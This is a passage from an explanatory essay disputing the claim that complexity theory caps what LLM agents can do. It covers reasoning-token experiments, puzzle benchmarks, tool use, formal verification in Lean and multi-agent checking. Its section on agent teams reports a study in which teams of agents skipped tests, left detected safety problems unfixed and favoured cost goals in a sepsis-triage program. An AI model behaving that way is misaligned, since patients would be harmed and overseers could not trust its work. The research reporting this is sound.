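They then gave these tasks to GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, with inputs of up to about 100 items. Accuracy soon fell to the level of guessing with reasoning switched off, but was nearly perfect at every size with it on. The number of reasoning tokens grew roughly in line with the input. In another test, the researchers switched off hidden reasoning and told the model to reason visibly in 50, 100 or 200 words. The two shorter limits hurt accuracy on large inputs, while 200 words were enough for near-perfect results on the second and third tasks.

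The first task shows the difference between what a transformer can express, meaning what it would compute under some setting of its parameters, and what it learns in training. One attention layer that weights all tokens equally computes the share of ones in a string, so in principle the task needs no chain. Tomlinson and colleagues' model rules out this solution because they assume that real attention loses information when it spreads over many tokens, and GPT-5.2 behaved as their model predicts. When they told it to count the ones one at a time in its visible answer, it often refused or jumped to a wrong total, although its hidden reasoning got the right answers.

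The proofs about chains of thought therefore show that a transformer with the right parameters could do the work, but not that any model on sale has those parameters. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe relating the formal results to trained models as a central challenge for the field.

### The Sikkas' two replies

The Sikkas expected readers to ask about reasoning models, and they doubted that the extra tokens help. One of their two reasons is that each step of the reasoning still comes from a single pass, and a step may need more computation than a pass can supply.

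A model would probably fail to multiply two large matrices in one step of its reasoning, but it can take smaller steps. Any computation can proceed in steps as small as a Turing machine's, which consist of reading a symbol and applying a rule. Tomlinson and colleagues cite a proof that even their restricted device can solve any problem a computer can, given enough tokens. The Sikkas' point still applies to a model that takes steps too large for it, as GPT-5.2 did when it jumped to a total. Better training or a controlling program that prompts the model to take smaller steps might fix that.

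Their other reason, that models have far too few reasoning tokens for many complex tasks, is the better reply. A method that takes n³ steps for n items needs 8,000 steps for 20 items and a million for 100. At one token per step, a million steps would take more than 15 times the 64,000 tokens that some reasoning models could write in 2025. If the number of steps grows exponentially, the task exceeds any token limit with far fewer items.

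However, the budget depends on how engineers run the model and how much a customer will pay, and a controlling program can extend it by restarting the model with notes on its progress. The budget also matters only for work the model does in writing. A program can carry out a million simple steps in well under a second.

### The Tower of Hanoi experiments

As evidence, the Sikkas cite an experiment by Apple researchers. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (June 2025) tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle that they could make gradually larger. In the best known, the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of disks stands on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks,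 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

The models, which included Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, had to write out every move without tools. Claude and DeepSeek could write up to 64,000 tokens. The researchers collected 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size and checked every move with a simulator. Claude solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time, but the models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and with more disks their accuracy fell to near zero. In the eight-disk puzzle, the first mistake typically came around move 40. As the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had most of their token budget left. Including the solution method in the prompt didn't help.

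The Sikkas note that the puzzle “inherently requires an exponential time computation”. The number of moves does grow exponentially with the number of disks, but eight disks take only 255 moves, and a simple rule determines each one. A single pass through the small Llama model performs more than 100 billion operations, so computational complexity can't explain a failure at eight disks.

The experiment drew several published replies. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus, pointed out that some of the puzzles had no solution. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of people have to cross in a boat without anyone being left in the wrong company. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet the Apple researchers had counted these attempts as failures. They dropped those cases from the revised paper, but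 noted that the models mostly failed from three pairs onward, and three pairs can cross in 11 moves.

Lawsen also argued that models stopped early to avoid very long answers, and quoted output from one model stating that it was doing so. This explains much less, because 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks at about ten tokens per move, and Lawsen acknowledged that most models had collapsed before nine disks. The Apple researchers replied that the first wrong moves came long before the models reached the token limit. In the later *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), models had 30,000 tokens for the same puzzle and never reached the limit.

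Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the length explanation by asking Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. On the Tower of Hanoi, it still had trouble from around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling from four disks and often moving pieces back and forth without progress. Gemini reliably solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes up to 200 moves, but had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The number of moves was therefore a poor guide to how difficult a puzzle was for the model.

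Small errors also add up over a long solution. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, calculated that a model with a 99.99% chance of getting each move right has a 44% chance of completing the 8,191 moves for 13 disks. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports this with an experiment in which language models were asked for the opening moves of a ten-disk puzzle, with the disks relabelled at random so that a memorised solution wouldn't help. Accuracy fell as the number of moves increased, and the decline fitted the researchers' model of accumulating small random errors.

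A fixed chance of error per move doesn't fit the Apple results, though. A model that completes 31 moves correctly 97% of the time should complete 255 moves about 78% of the time, but Claude's accuracy at that length was close to zero. Its individual moves must have become less reliable as the puzzle grew. Nobody has fully explained why, but the failures were mistakes in carrying out easy steps, which theorems about computational complexity don't predict.

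### Later models on the same puzzles

Newer models still fail on large puzzles when they have to write out every step. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on nine kinds of puzzle, including Sudoku and Rubik's Cube. The six included GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, leading models at the end of 2025. On each kind of puzzle, accuracy was high for small puzzles but dropped sharply past a certain size, often by more than 50%. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help.

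Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, kept the models the same and changed the program around them. They used the Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping, in which n red and n blue checkers on a line have to swap ends by sliding and jumping. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. The prompt explained the method, and the models had no tools. Most models got further when the program asked for one move at a time, showing only the current position, than when they wrote out the whole solution.

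On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini got any given move wrong in at most 8% of its attempts. At that rate, asking for each move several times and taking the most common answer removes nearly all the errors, and another team used this approach to complete more than a million moves. In Checkers Jumping, most moves were easy, but on a few o4-mini was wrong more than half the time, so the most common answer could be wrong too. Different models often failed on largely different moves. If those moves had simply needed too much computation, all the models should have failed on the same ones.

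Pushkin and Abbé solved this by having the model predict eight moves ahead whenever its answers disagreed, and combining predictions made from successive positions. With this method, o4-mini solved the puzzle with 13 checkers on each side, which takes 195 moves, in 76% of runs, compared with none when it predicted one move at a time with voting. GPT-5.2 solved it with 17 on each side, which takes 323 moves, in 80% of runs. So a different controlling program let the same model complete a longer computation, which shouldn't be possible if whatever limits a single response also limits an agent.

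### Handing the work to a program

Most agents don't have to write out hundreds of moves, because they can write a program and run it. Lawsen asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 for a short program that prints the solution to the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, which has 32,767 moves. They nearly always produced a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed at eight disks when asked to write out the moves itself.

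Shojaee and colleagues excluded tools because they wanted to study reasoning, and compared the rule to a maths exam in which students must integrate by hand. The rule is sensible for that purpose, but a company using an agent has no reason to impose it. Once the agent runs a program, an ordinary processor does the computation, which is not subject to the N² · d ceiling or the fixed number of layers.

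The Sikkas' travelling salesperson example shows how much this can change. The problem is to find the shortest tour that visits every city once and returns to the start. They use it mainly to argue that agents can't check each other's answers, but they also treat comparing every possible tour as unavoidable. With n cities there are (n − 1)!/2 tours, where (n − 1)! is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to n − 1. For 20 cities, that is about 6 × 10¹⁶ tours, and a computer examining a billion per second would need almost two years.

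In 1962 Michael Held and Richard Karp published a method that finds the shortest tour without examining them all. If a tour passes through Leeds, York and Hull, in some order, before it leaves Hull for Lincoln, only the shortest way of covering those three cities and ending at Hull matters. The program can discard all the others. For every set S of cities, and every city j in it, the program stores C(S, j), the length of the shortest path from the starting city that visits all of S and ends at j. It builds up from small sets to large ones with the rule

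C(S, j) = the smallest value of C(S without j, i) + distance(i, j),

where i runs through the other cities in S. At the end, it adds the distance home and picks the shortest tour.

The Held-Karp method has to consider at most 2²⁰ sets of cities, 20 possible last cities and 20 possible cities before the last. That gives about 4 × 10⁸ steps, which take less than half a second at a billion steps per second. The Sikkas' claim that every tour must be compared excludes “precomputed bounds, heuristics, or other approximations”, but Held-Karp isn't an approximation, because it always finds the shortest tour. Standard textbooks describe it, and an agent can write the few dozen lines of code it needs, run them and report the answer.

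Having a tool doesn't guarantee that an agent will use it well. Khan and his colleagues gave two OpenAI models a Python interpreter and asked them to solve River Crossing with 20 pairs and a boat for four. GPT-4o used a plausible but wrong method and returned an invalid solution. The reasoning model o4-mini also began with a wrong method, but it tested the result, found the mistake and switched to a method that worked. Without the interpreter, o4-mini failed with just five pairs and sometimes answered that the puzzle was impossible. These were individual demonstrations with two older models, so they don't establish how often either outcome occurs.

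### What an agent needs for a long task

If an agent isn't limited by the work done in one pass, it must be limited by something else. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) develops a theory of the resources an agent uses when the model inside it stays the same. These resources are measured by how often the controlling program calls the model, how much text it sends, how much it stores between calls and how many checks it makes.

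Two agents with the same model can differ greatly in how much text they send it and how many times they call it. If a task has n steps and each depends only on the one before, the total text sent grows with n² when the program sends the whole history every time, but only with n when it sends just the previous result. Storage can also reduce the number of calls. In one kind of task, the agent needs its earlier results again in a scrambled order. The number of calls grows with n if the agent can store all of them, but with n² if it can store very few and has to keep recomputing the rest.

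To test the theory, Zhao and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra, a much stronger OpenAI model than those in the Hanoi experiments. They joined maths problems into chains of 16, each problem needing the answer to the previous one. When the model did a whole chain in one call, it got every problem right in 64 of 70 chains. When it worked one problem at a time, received only the information it needed and had each answer checked, it got all 70 chains right. The sample is small, but the theorems about single passes give no reason to expect splitting up the work to help.

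Errors still have to be dealt with, and the paper gives a formula for doing so efficiently. Suppose that each step goes wrong with probability ε, and that the agent checks its work after every k steps and redoes those k steps if it finds a mistake. One attempt at k steps costs k calls plus c, the cost of a check. It succeeds with probability (1 − ε)ᵏ, so on average the agent needs 1/(1 − ε)ᵏ attempts. A task of n steps has n/k such stretches, and its expected cost is

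(n/k) · (k + c) / (1 − ε)ᵏ.

In a test with chains of 16 arithmetic steps on 16-digit numbers, GPT-6 Astra made an error on about 4.9% of steps. Without checks, it got the final answer right in 51 of 100 chains. If each check counts as one call, the formula predicts about 34 calls per chain for checking every step, 38 for checking only at the end and 24.4 for checking every four steps. The measured figure for checking every four steps was 24.2. In a separate test of that policy, the agent failed on one chain in 100. An ordinary program did the checking in these tests and made no mistakes. In most office work, an agent may not have such a reliable check.

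### Tasks beyond every computer

The second premise is therefore false as the Sikkas state it. Each pass inside an agent can still carry out only a limited sequence of dependent operations. But the agent can divide the work into smaller steps, keep the results and hand long calculations to other software. How much it can do depends on how reliable its steps are and how many its owner will pay for.

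Some tasks remain out of reach, but conventional software can't do them either. Printing the Sikkas' 10³⁰ strings is one example. The Held-Karp method also becomes impractical as the number of cities grows. At a billion steps per second, it would take about 20 days for 40 cities and more than 100,000 years for 60. Other exact methods are much faster on many real maps, but nobody has found one that is fast for every possible map.

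The travelling salesperson problem is one of a large family of problems called NP-hard. A polynomial-time method for any of them would give one for every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Most theorists believe no such method exists. Tomlinson and colleagues point out that, if they are right, no chain of thought of polynomial length can solve these problems in every case.

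A few tasks are impossible however much time is available. In 1936 Turing proved that no program can determine, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop. An agent asked to determine this for any software a customer might send would sometimes fail, and so would any tool it called.

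## Whether agents can check each other's work

The second premise of the dead-end argument applies to checking work as well as doing it. In a corollary to their theorem, Sikka and Sikka state that people can give agents some tasks whose results no language model can correctly verify. They also make the stronger claim that verification “is often harder than the task itself”.

In the Sikkas' argument, one agent carries out a task that needs n³ steps or more, and another checks whether the answer is right. Because the checker also runs on a language model, the Sikkas allow it only N² · d operations. They assume that checking the answer takes at least about as many steps as doing the task, and conclude that the checker will in general fail.

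This matters to companies because automatic checking is the usual remedy for an unreliable agent. Suppose an agent gets 10 out of 100 invoices wrong. If a second agent catches and corrects nine of those mistakes, one invoice stays wrong. If only a person can catch them, the company has to pay someone to check all 100.

The N² · d limit applies to one pass through a model, and an agent checking work can make as many passes as the agent that did it. The assumption that checking an answer is at least as hard as finding it is a separate mistake, because many answers take far fewer steps to check than to find.

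### Finding an answer and checking it

Suppose a college has to fit 30 exams into 10 time slots so that no student has two exams at once. There are 10³⁰ ways to assign the slots. Scheduling software can often find a timetable without trying them all, but no known method is fast for every set of exams. Checking a finished timetable is easy, because 30 exams make only 435 pairs and the checker just has to look for a pair that shares a slot and a student.

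The exam problem belongs to NP, the class of yes-or-no problems, such as whether a timetable without clashes exists, for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a computer that can solve a problem quickly doesn't need a proposed solution. Most theorists believe that NP also contains problems outside P. If they are right, finding a solution is sometimes much harder than checking one, as with the exam problem.

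hwayne, the Lobsters user who compared a single pass to a processor's clock cycle, raised this objection too. In hwayne's words, the Sikkas' argument is a “bog-standard conflation of solving time and verification time”.

Even matrix multiplication, one of the Sikkas' examples, is easier to check than to do. In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a quick test of whether a matrix C is the product of A and B. The checker picks a random column r of zeros and ones. It multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares that with C multiplied by r. If C is the true product, the two columns always match. If C is wrong anywhere, they differ at least half the time. After 20 rounds, each with a new random column, a wrong product has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing.

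Each round takes about 3n² multiplications. For two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, 20 rounds take 60 million multiplications, while computing the product the ordinary way takes a billion. OpenAI's proof that 9/4 is the exact exponent of matrix multiplication implies that, for large enough matrices, every method of computing the product takes more arithmetic than this check.

A checker can also redo the task and compare the answers, so checking a task with a single right answer never has to take much longer than solving it. This doesn't work when many different answers are acceptable, as with computer programs. Writing a program is often much easier than making sure it never fails, so the Sikkas' stronger claim is right about some software.

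### Short tours and shortest tours

The Sikkas' main example of a hard check is the travelling salesperson problem, where the checker has to confirm that an agent's tour is the shortest possible. The Held-Karp method makes this easy for 20 cities, but the Sikkas are right that it can be very hard for larger numbers of cities.

Checking that a route is short enough is much easier. If a courier company wants a route of at most 900 miles, the checker adds up 20 distances and makes sure the route visits every city once. Whether such a route exists is a question in NP, like the exam problem.

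A checker can also often show that a tour is close to the shortest. Every tour uses two roads at each city, one to arrive and one to leave. The checker adds up the two shortest roads at every city, then halves the total because each road in a tour is counted twice, once at each end. No tour can be shorter than the result. If that is 880 miles, a 900-mile tour is at most 2.3% longer than the best one. This simple bound is often well below the length of the shortest tour, but routing software can compute tighter ones. The Sikkas' argument excludes such bounds, but a company can use them.

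Most businesses need a plan that works and doesn't cost too much. A courier company wants a route that reaches every customer within the driver's shift and costs less than last week's. If the route is 2% longer than the best possible one, the company spends a little more on fuel. A workable, affordable plan is also enough in the Sikkas' examples of packing a warehouse and scheduling airline crews. A program can easily check that the boxes fit and that every pilot gets the required rest, even if nobody can prove that the plan is the best available.

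Software is different because customers often need a guarantee that covers every case. A bank wants to know that no sequence of requests will make its payment system send money twice. The Sikkas point out that the number of states a program can be in grows exponentially with its size. A program with only 50 on-off settings has about 10¹⁵ possible states, too many to test one by one. They consider software an especially relevant example because writing and verifying it is one of the most common uses of language models.

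### How a computer checks a proof

A proof can cover every case without going through them one at a time. For example, nobody has to try every pair of numbers to know that a + b always equals b + a. Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, lets a computer check such reasoning. In Lean, this fact and its proof fit on one line:

`theorem swap (a b : ℕ) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b`

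The part before `:=` is the statement, where ℕ means the whole numbers from zero up. The part after it is the proof, which here only cites a theorem from Lean's library. A small program called the kernel checks that this theorem, applied to a and b, gives exactly the statement. If the proof cited the matching theorem about multiplication instead, the kernel would reject it. Longer proofs have many such steps, and the kernel checks them all by the same fixed rules, whoever wrote them.

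A language model can therefore write the proof without anyone having to trust the model. People have to trust the kernel, which is small and the same for every proof, and check that the statement means what they intend. Suppose a company asks for a proof that its software never pays an invoice twice, and the Lean statement identifies invoices by number. A correct proof then doesn't rule out paying a bill that a supplier has sent twice under different numbers.

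Harmonic, co-founded by Tudor Achim, built its system Aristotle on this division of labour. In *Aristotle* (2025), Achim, Best and colleagues presented it as a theorem prover at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. A user can give Aristotle a Lean file in which some statements lack proofs. Aristotle tries to supply the missing proofs and leaves the rest of the file alone, as *Machine-Verifying Toom-Cook Multiplication with Integer Evaluation Points* (2026) describes. The kernel then checks the result.

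In October 2026 Harmonic extended Aristotle from mathematics to software and chip design, according to KSL's *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification*. A conventional program first translates the customer's code into Lean. Aristotle then searches for a proof one step at a time and tries another approach whenever Lean rejects a step. Harmonic promises on its product page, *Aristotle*, that a result “never rests on the AI being right”. That is true of the proof, but if a customer describes the desired property in plain English, such as “The response is never longer than the request”, Aristotle also writes the formal statement. The customer then depends on the AI having understood the sentence, unless someone who can read Lean checks the formal statement.

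Lean makes it visible when an agent fails to complete a proof, though it doesn't make the agent capable of finding one. *LeanMarathon* (2026) compares Aristotle with a rival system, also called LeanMarathon, on results from two research papers. Aristotle worked for more than 40 hours on one and more than 24 on the other without completing either. In each file, it marked the missing parts with "sorry", the word Lean users put where a proof has a gap. LeanMarathon proved every target. Its developers ran the comparison, so it may favour their system, but nobody could mistake Aristotle's unfinished files for complete proofs. An agent writing an ordinary report can leave a gap without labelling it.

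### The long proofs of 2026

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof ran to 129 pages and took mathematicians months to check. In September 2026 Anthropic released the first complete version that a computer can check. Its agents, running on a Claude model, wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026).

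Martin (2026) reports in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that dozens of agents took part and produced about 6 billion tokens. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state. They succeeded after moving to a platform called Prove2Me, which records how each statement depends on smaller ones. An agent could look up which statements still needed proofs, work on one in its own file, and leave the result for others to use.

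In November Anthropic repeated the work with 1,000 agents, without Prove2Me or a researcher directing them. One agent led the other 999, which claimed tasks and shared notes through an ordinary database, and a grading program checked the proofs they submitted. The team finished in 28.7 hours with a third of the tokens, and its proof was one-seventh as long. The team had a head start, since Anthropic supplied a list of 60 statements to prove, the definitions they used and 47 smaller results from the September proof.

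Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had been leading a multi-year project to formalise the theorem. He wrote on his blog, in Xena's *FLT* (2026), that he had compiled Anthropic's September proof himself and run a separate checking tool on it, which it passed. Compiling it took nearly 20 times as long as compiling Lean's whole mathematics library, on a machine with 96 processor cores, but Buzzard didn't have to read 13 million lines or trust the agents that wrote them. He also pointed out that mathematicians already believed the theorem and learned almost nothing new about it from the work.

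The final statement is only a few lines long, so a mathematician can easily confirm that it is Fermat's theorem. The intermediate statements are harder to match with the literature. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, found that some of them are narrower than the results in the papers they follow, or use different definitions. None of the differences he examined was a mathematical error, but anyone who wants to reuse an intermediate theorem has to read its exact statement.

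In October the company Axiom Math completed an even larger project, formalizing the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 ways to rotate a cube so that it looks the same. All other finite groups are built from the finite simple groups, and the classification is a complete list of them. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's staff directed dozens of agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days, according to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026).

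The agents' work exposed mistakes in the published proof, which human experts had relied on for decades. Most were small, such as errors in tables, but Axiom also had to resolve 34 departures from the published record that were more notable. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, describes a problem in a published argument for the theorem, which they avoided by taking another route.

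Programs can check proofs about everyday software in the same way. In October, Anthropic worked with a company called Theorem and used Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programmers build on. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the work also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs cover particular properties, so the libraries may still have other faults, but they are the kind of guarantee that the Sikkas thought agents could not in general provide.

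In all these projects, an ordinary program did the final checking. This is compatible with a narrow reading of the Sikkas' corollary, which is about what language models can verify. The corollary therefore doesn't stop a company from checking an agent's work automatically, provided someone can state precisely what a correct result is.

### Agents reviewing agents

For most office work, nobody has written such a statement. A program can confirm that a reply to a customer quotes the right order number and refund. It is much harder to define formally what it means for the reply to answer the complaint, or for a market report to include everything that matters. A company that wants to check these things automatically has to use another language model to judge them.

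A second model can be useful as a checker. When Asher compared the Fermat proof with the published papers, he had one AI agent write each comparison and another check it against both the paper and the code. The published examples include corrections from that check. This is only one person's experience, and he doesn't give an error rate.

The Sikkas write that several models working together “can obviously achieve higher abilities” than one. They cite Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky, two founders of artificial intelligence, who argued that intelligence can emerge from parts that are not intelligent. The Sikkas don't explain how this fits with their corollary that one model's attempt to check another's work generally fails.

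*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, November 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents that used the same model, for each of five Claude models. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had 400 made-up patient records to work with, and the researchers tested the finished program on another 100.

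The instructions set two goals that no program could meet together: catching at least 95% of sepsis cases and keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so even a program that treated only 27 of them and discharged everyone else would have cost $1,445 per patient. The agents had to decide how much safety to give up for lower costs.

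In each team, a project manager divided the work into eight parts and gave one to each of eight programmers. The researchers ran most combinations of model and team design about 30 times. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' programs caught sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's programs. The difference was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

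The researchers then added reviews. In some teams each programmer had a dedicated reviewer, in others the programmers reviewed one another's work, and in others the manager reviewed everything. A programmer couldn't finish a part until the reviewer approved it. None of these arrangements reliably closed the gap, even when the researchers told reviewers to test whether the whole system was safe.

The agents could easily check the program by running it on their labelled patient records to see how many sepsis cases it missed. But agents in teams did this less often than agents working alone, and when they did find a problem, they were less likely to try to fix it. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders who don't help in an emergency because others are present.

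Averaged over the five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than teams. When the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it, the difference shrank to 4 points. This result fits missing checks as the cause much better than it fits computational complexity, though a statistical adjustment can't prove causation.

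The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write down what a safe system had to do and put one programmer in charge of the whole system's safety, with permission to change anyone's code. With both measures, the teams performed about as safely as single agents on the sepsis task.

The results were less clear in a second task, building a program that recommends news articles, where safety meant recommending less misinformation. The gap was 3 points for Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 for the other four models. Missing checks consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. The researchers had designed both tasks so that safety and business goals conflicted. The gaps therefore show which goal the teams favoured, and a lower safety score usually came with a better business score. In *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues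 (2026) had found the same pattern across 12 tasks.

Srinivasan and colleagues also had agents write consulting proposals, which are closer to ordinary office work. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored each proposal five times for ethics and business value. Repeated scoring evens out random variation, but it can't correct a mistake the grader makes every time. Companies face the same problem when a checking agent runs on the same model as the agent it checks, since both may misread an instruction the same way.

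In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a “growing chasm” between what AI can do on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. As evidence, they cite a test in which leading agents carried out open-ended AI research and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Such a gap is likely because developers can train a model on millions of problems if a program can check the answers, and an agent at work can keep trying until its answer passes. An agent writing a research paper or a market report has no such program to check its work.

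Many office tasks combine both kinds of work. When an agent processes an expense claim, a program can check that the receipts add up and that nobody has claimed them before. But whether £90 was reasonable for a client dinner depends on the company's customs and who the client was. A second agent can give an opinion, though both agents may lack this information.

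## Computational complexity and the difficulty of office work

An agent may well misjudge whether £90 was reasonable for a client dinner, even though the decision takes hardly any computation. The dead-end argument instead predicts failures on tasks that need too much computation. Its third premise is that much of the work companies want to give agents needs more than the limit allows. But agents can run a model many times and pass long calculations to other software, so they are not limited to N² · d operations. The premise could still hold in another form, if much office work needed more computation than a company could afford.

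### Two meanings of "complex"

In complexity theory, a task is complex if the number of steps grows quickly with the size of the input. Office workers call a task complex when it involves many people, exceptions, unwritten rules and computer systems that don't share data. Payroll is complex only in the office sense. Each payslip takes a few dozen calculations, so a computer can work out 10,000 of them in a fraction of a second, and doubling the number of employees only doubles the work. The payroll department may still need days because, for example, a manager promised an employee a backdated rise without telling the department and two systems have different records of who left in March.

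Sikka and Sikka always use "complexity" to mean computational complexity, but most of the uses for agents that they list are difficult in the way office work is. For example, they don't estimate how many steps it takes to buy goods or file taxes. Their examples of tasks that take exponential time, such as crew scheduling and vehicle routing, are standard problems from complexity theory, and software is the only area that appears both in these examples and in their list of uses for agents.

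The table sets the two kinds of difficulty side by side for six common tasks.

| Task | How the computing work grows | What often makes it hard in an office |
|---|---|---|
| Matching invoices to orders | About n log n steps for n invoices, by sorting both lists | Missing order numbers, part deliveries, discounts nobody recorded |
| Booking travel | In proportion to the number of options, once a booking site has listed them | The traveller's preferences, company policy, a meeting that may move |
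| Making a staff roster | Exponentially in the worst case, for every known exact method | Who will swap shifts, who shouldn't work together |
| Planning delivery routes | Exponentially in the worst case, for every known exact method | Traffic, customers who are out, a gate that closes at five |
| Checking software | Exponentially with the number of settings, if the check covers every state | Deciding what the software is supposed to do |
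| Drafting a contract | Hardly any calculation beyond reading and writing text | What the client wants and what the other side will accept |

Invoices, travel and contracts require far too little computation to stop an agent. Rosters, routes and software need a closer look, because their worst cases may be very unlike the cases a company meets.

### Rosters, routes and lump payments

Suppose a hospital ward has 20 nurses and needs a roster for four weeks. Each nurse can work an early, late or night shift on each day, or have the day off, which gives 4⁵⁶⁰ possible rosters, or about 10³³⁷. Rostering, like the travelling salesperson problem, is NP-hard in its general form, so nobody knows a method that is fast for every ward and every set of rules. Theorists prove such results by constructing unusual rostering problems whose rules encode some other hard problem, and a hospital may never encounter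 one of these.

Many real rosters are easy to draw up. If the ward has nurses to spare, so many rosters are acceptable that software soon finds one. If it is badly short of nurses, simple arithmetic may show that no roster exists. For example, 12 nurses working five shifts a week can cover 60 shifts, but a ward that needs three nurses on each of the week's 21 shifts has 63 to fill. The slow cases tend to be those where the ward has only just enough nurses and almost every choice rules out another. Even then, the manager can make the problem easier by paying for an agency nurse on, say, Thursday night.

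Delivery companies rarely insist on the shortest route either. One common method starts with any tour and tries to improve it two legs at a time. If the van drives from A to B and later from C to D, the program tries going from A to C and from B to D instead, with the stops in between in reverse order. It keeps the change if the tour gets shorter. A tour of 100 stops has only 4,850 pairs of legs to try, and the program repeats the process until no change helps. The result is usually within several percent of the shortest tour, and more elaborate versions do better. Closing the remaining gap is often not worthwhile because the driving times are themselves estimates, and rain that adds 20% to a journey can change which tour is fastest.

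A program can quickly solve the clerk's problem of working out which invoices a lump payment covers, even though the number of combinations also grows exponentially and reaches about 1.1 trillion with 40 unpaid invoices. The program keeps a list of the totals it can reach, without recording every combination that reaches them. It starts with zero, takes the invoices one by one, and adds each amount to every total already on the list. A payment of £20,000 is two million pence, so the list never needs more than about two million entries. Forty invoices therefore take about 80 million steps, which is less than a tenth of a second at a billion steps per second. The method becomes slow only if the amounts have many more digits than any customer's debt.

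The program will probably find too many answers. If the 40 invoices average £1,000, all the possible totals lie between zero and four million pence. The invoices can be combined in about 1.1 trillion ways, so on average about 275,000 different sets add up to the same amount, to the penny. Arithmetic can't show which set the customer meant to pay, so the clerk has to find the note that came with the payment or call the customer.

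### A clerk with one hour

Suppose a clerk has one hour for each task and can make one comparison per second, or 3,600 comparisons per task. Checking 100 invoices for duplicates by comparing every pair takes 4,950, so by the Sikkas' reasoning the clerk can't do it. Planning a round of 20 deliveries by comparing every tour would take nearly two billion years, and a supervisor who also has an hour couldn't check the result. By the Sikkas' definition, a route the clerk draws up from experience is a hallucination even if it is a good one.

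Clerks did all of this work before offices had computers. They sorted the invoices first, took another hour when they needed one, and settled for a good route. An agent can do the same, and it can also call routing software the company already owns.

The limit is real for both clerks and agents, since neither can list 10³⁰ strings. But companies buy agents to do work that clerks do now, and a limit that applies to both gives no reason to expect the agent to do worse. The third premise holds only if there are tasks that people manage well but that require more computation than an agent with a computer can supply. The Sikkas give no example of such a task. A clerk may be better at noticing that an hour isn't enough for a task, but that is a difference in judgement rather than in available computation.

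### Complexity and the length of a model's reasoning

Even when a model has to do all the work in writing, complexity theory is a poor guide to which tasks take it longest. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Complexity*, gave twelve standard problems to five open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They used two Nemotron models from NVIDIA, two gpt-oss models from OpenAI and one Qwen model from Alibaba. The problems involved lists of 10 to 100 items, with 32 examples at each size, and the models could not use tools.

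The researchers ranked the problems by the average number of tokens each model wrote, then by the worst-case number of steps the best established method takes. They compared the two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation ranged from 0.008 for the larger Nemotron model to 0.213 for the gpt-oss models. Six of the twelve problems are enough to show the mismatch.

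| Problem | Worst-case steps | Average tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Find four numbers in a list with a given sum | n³ | 1,968 |
| Find any subset of a list with a given sum | 2ⁿ | 3,508 |
| Find the unbroken stretch of a list with the largest sum | n | 4,411 |
| Sort a list | n log n | 5,466 |
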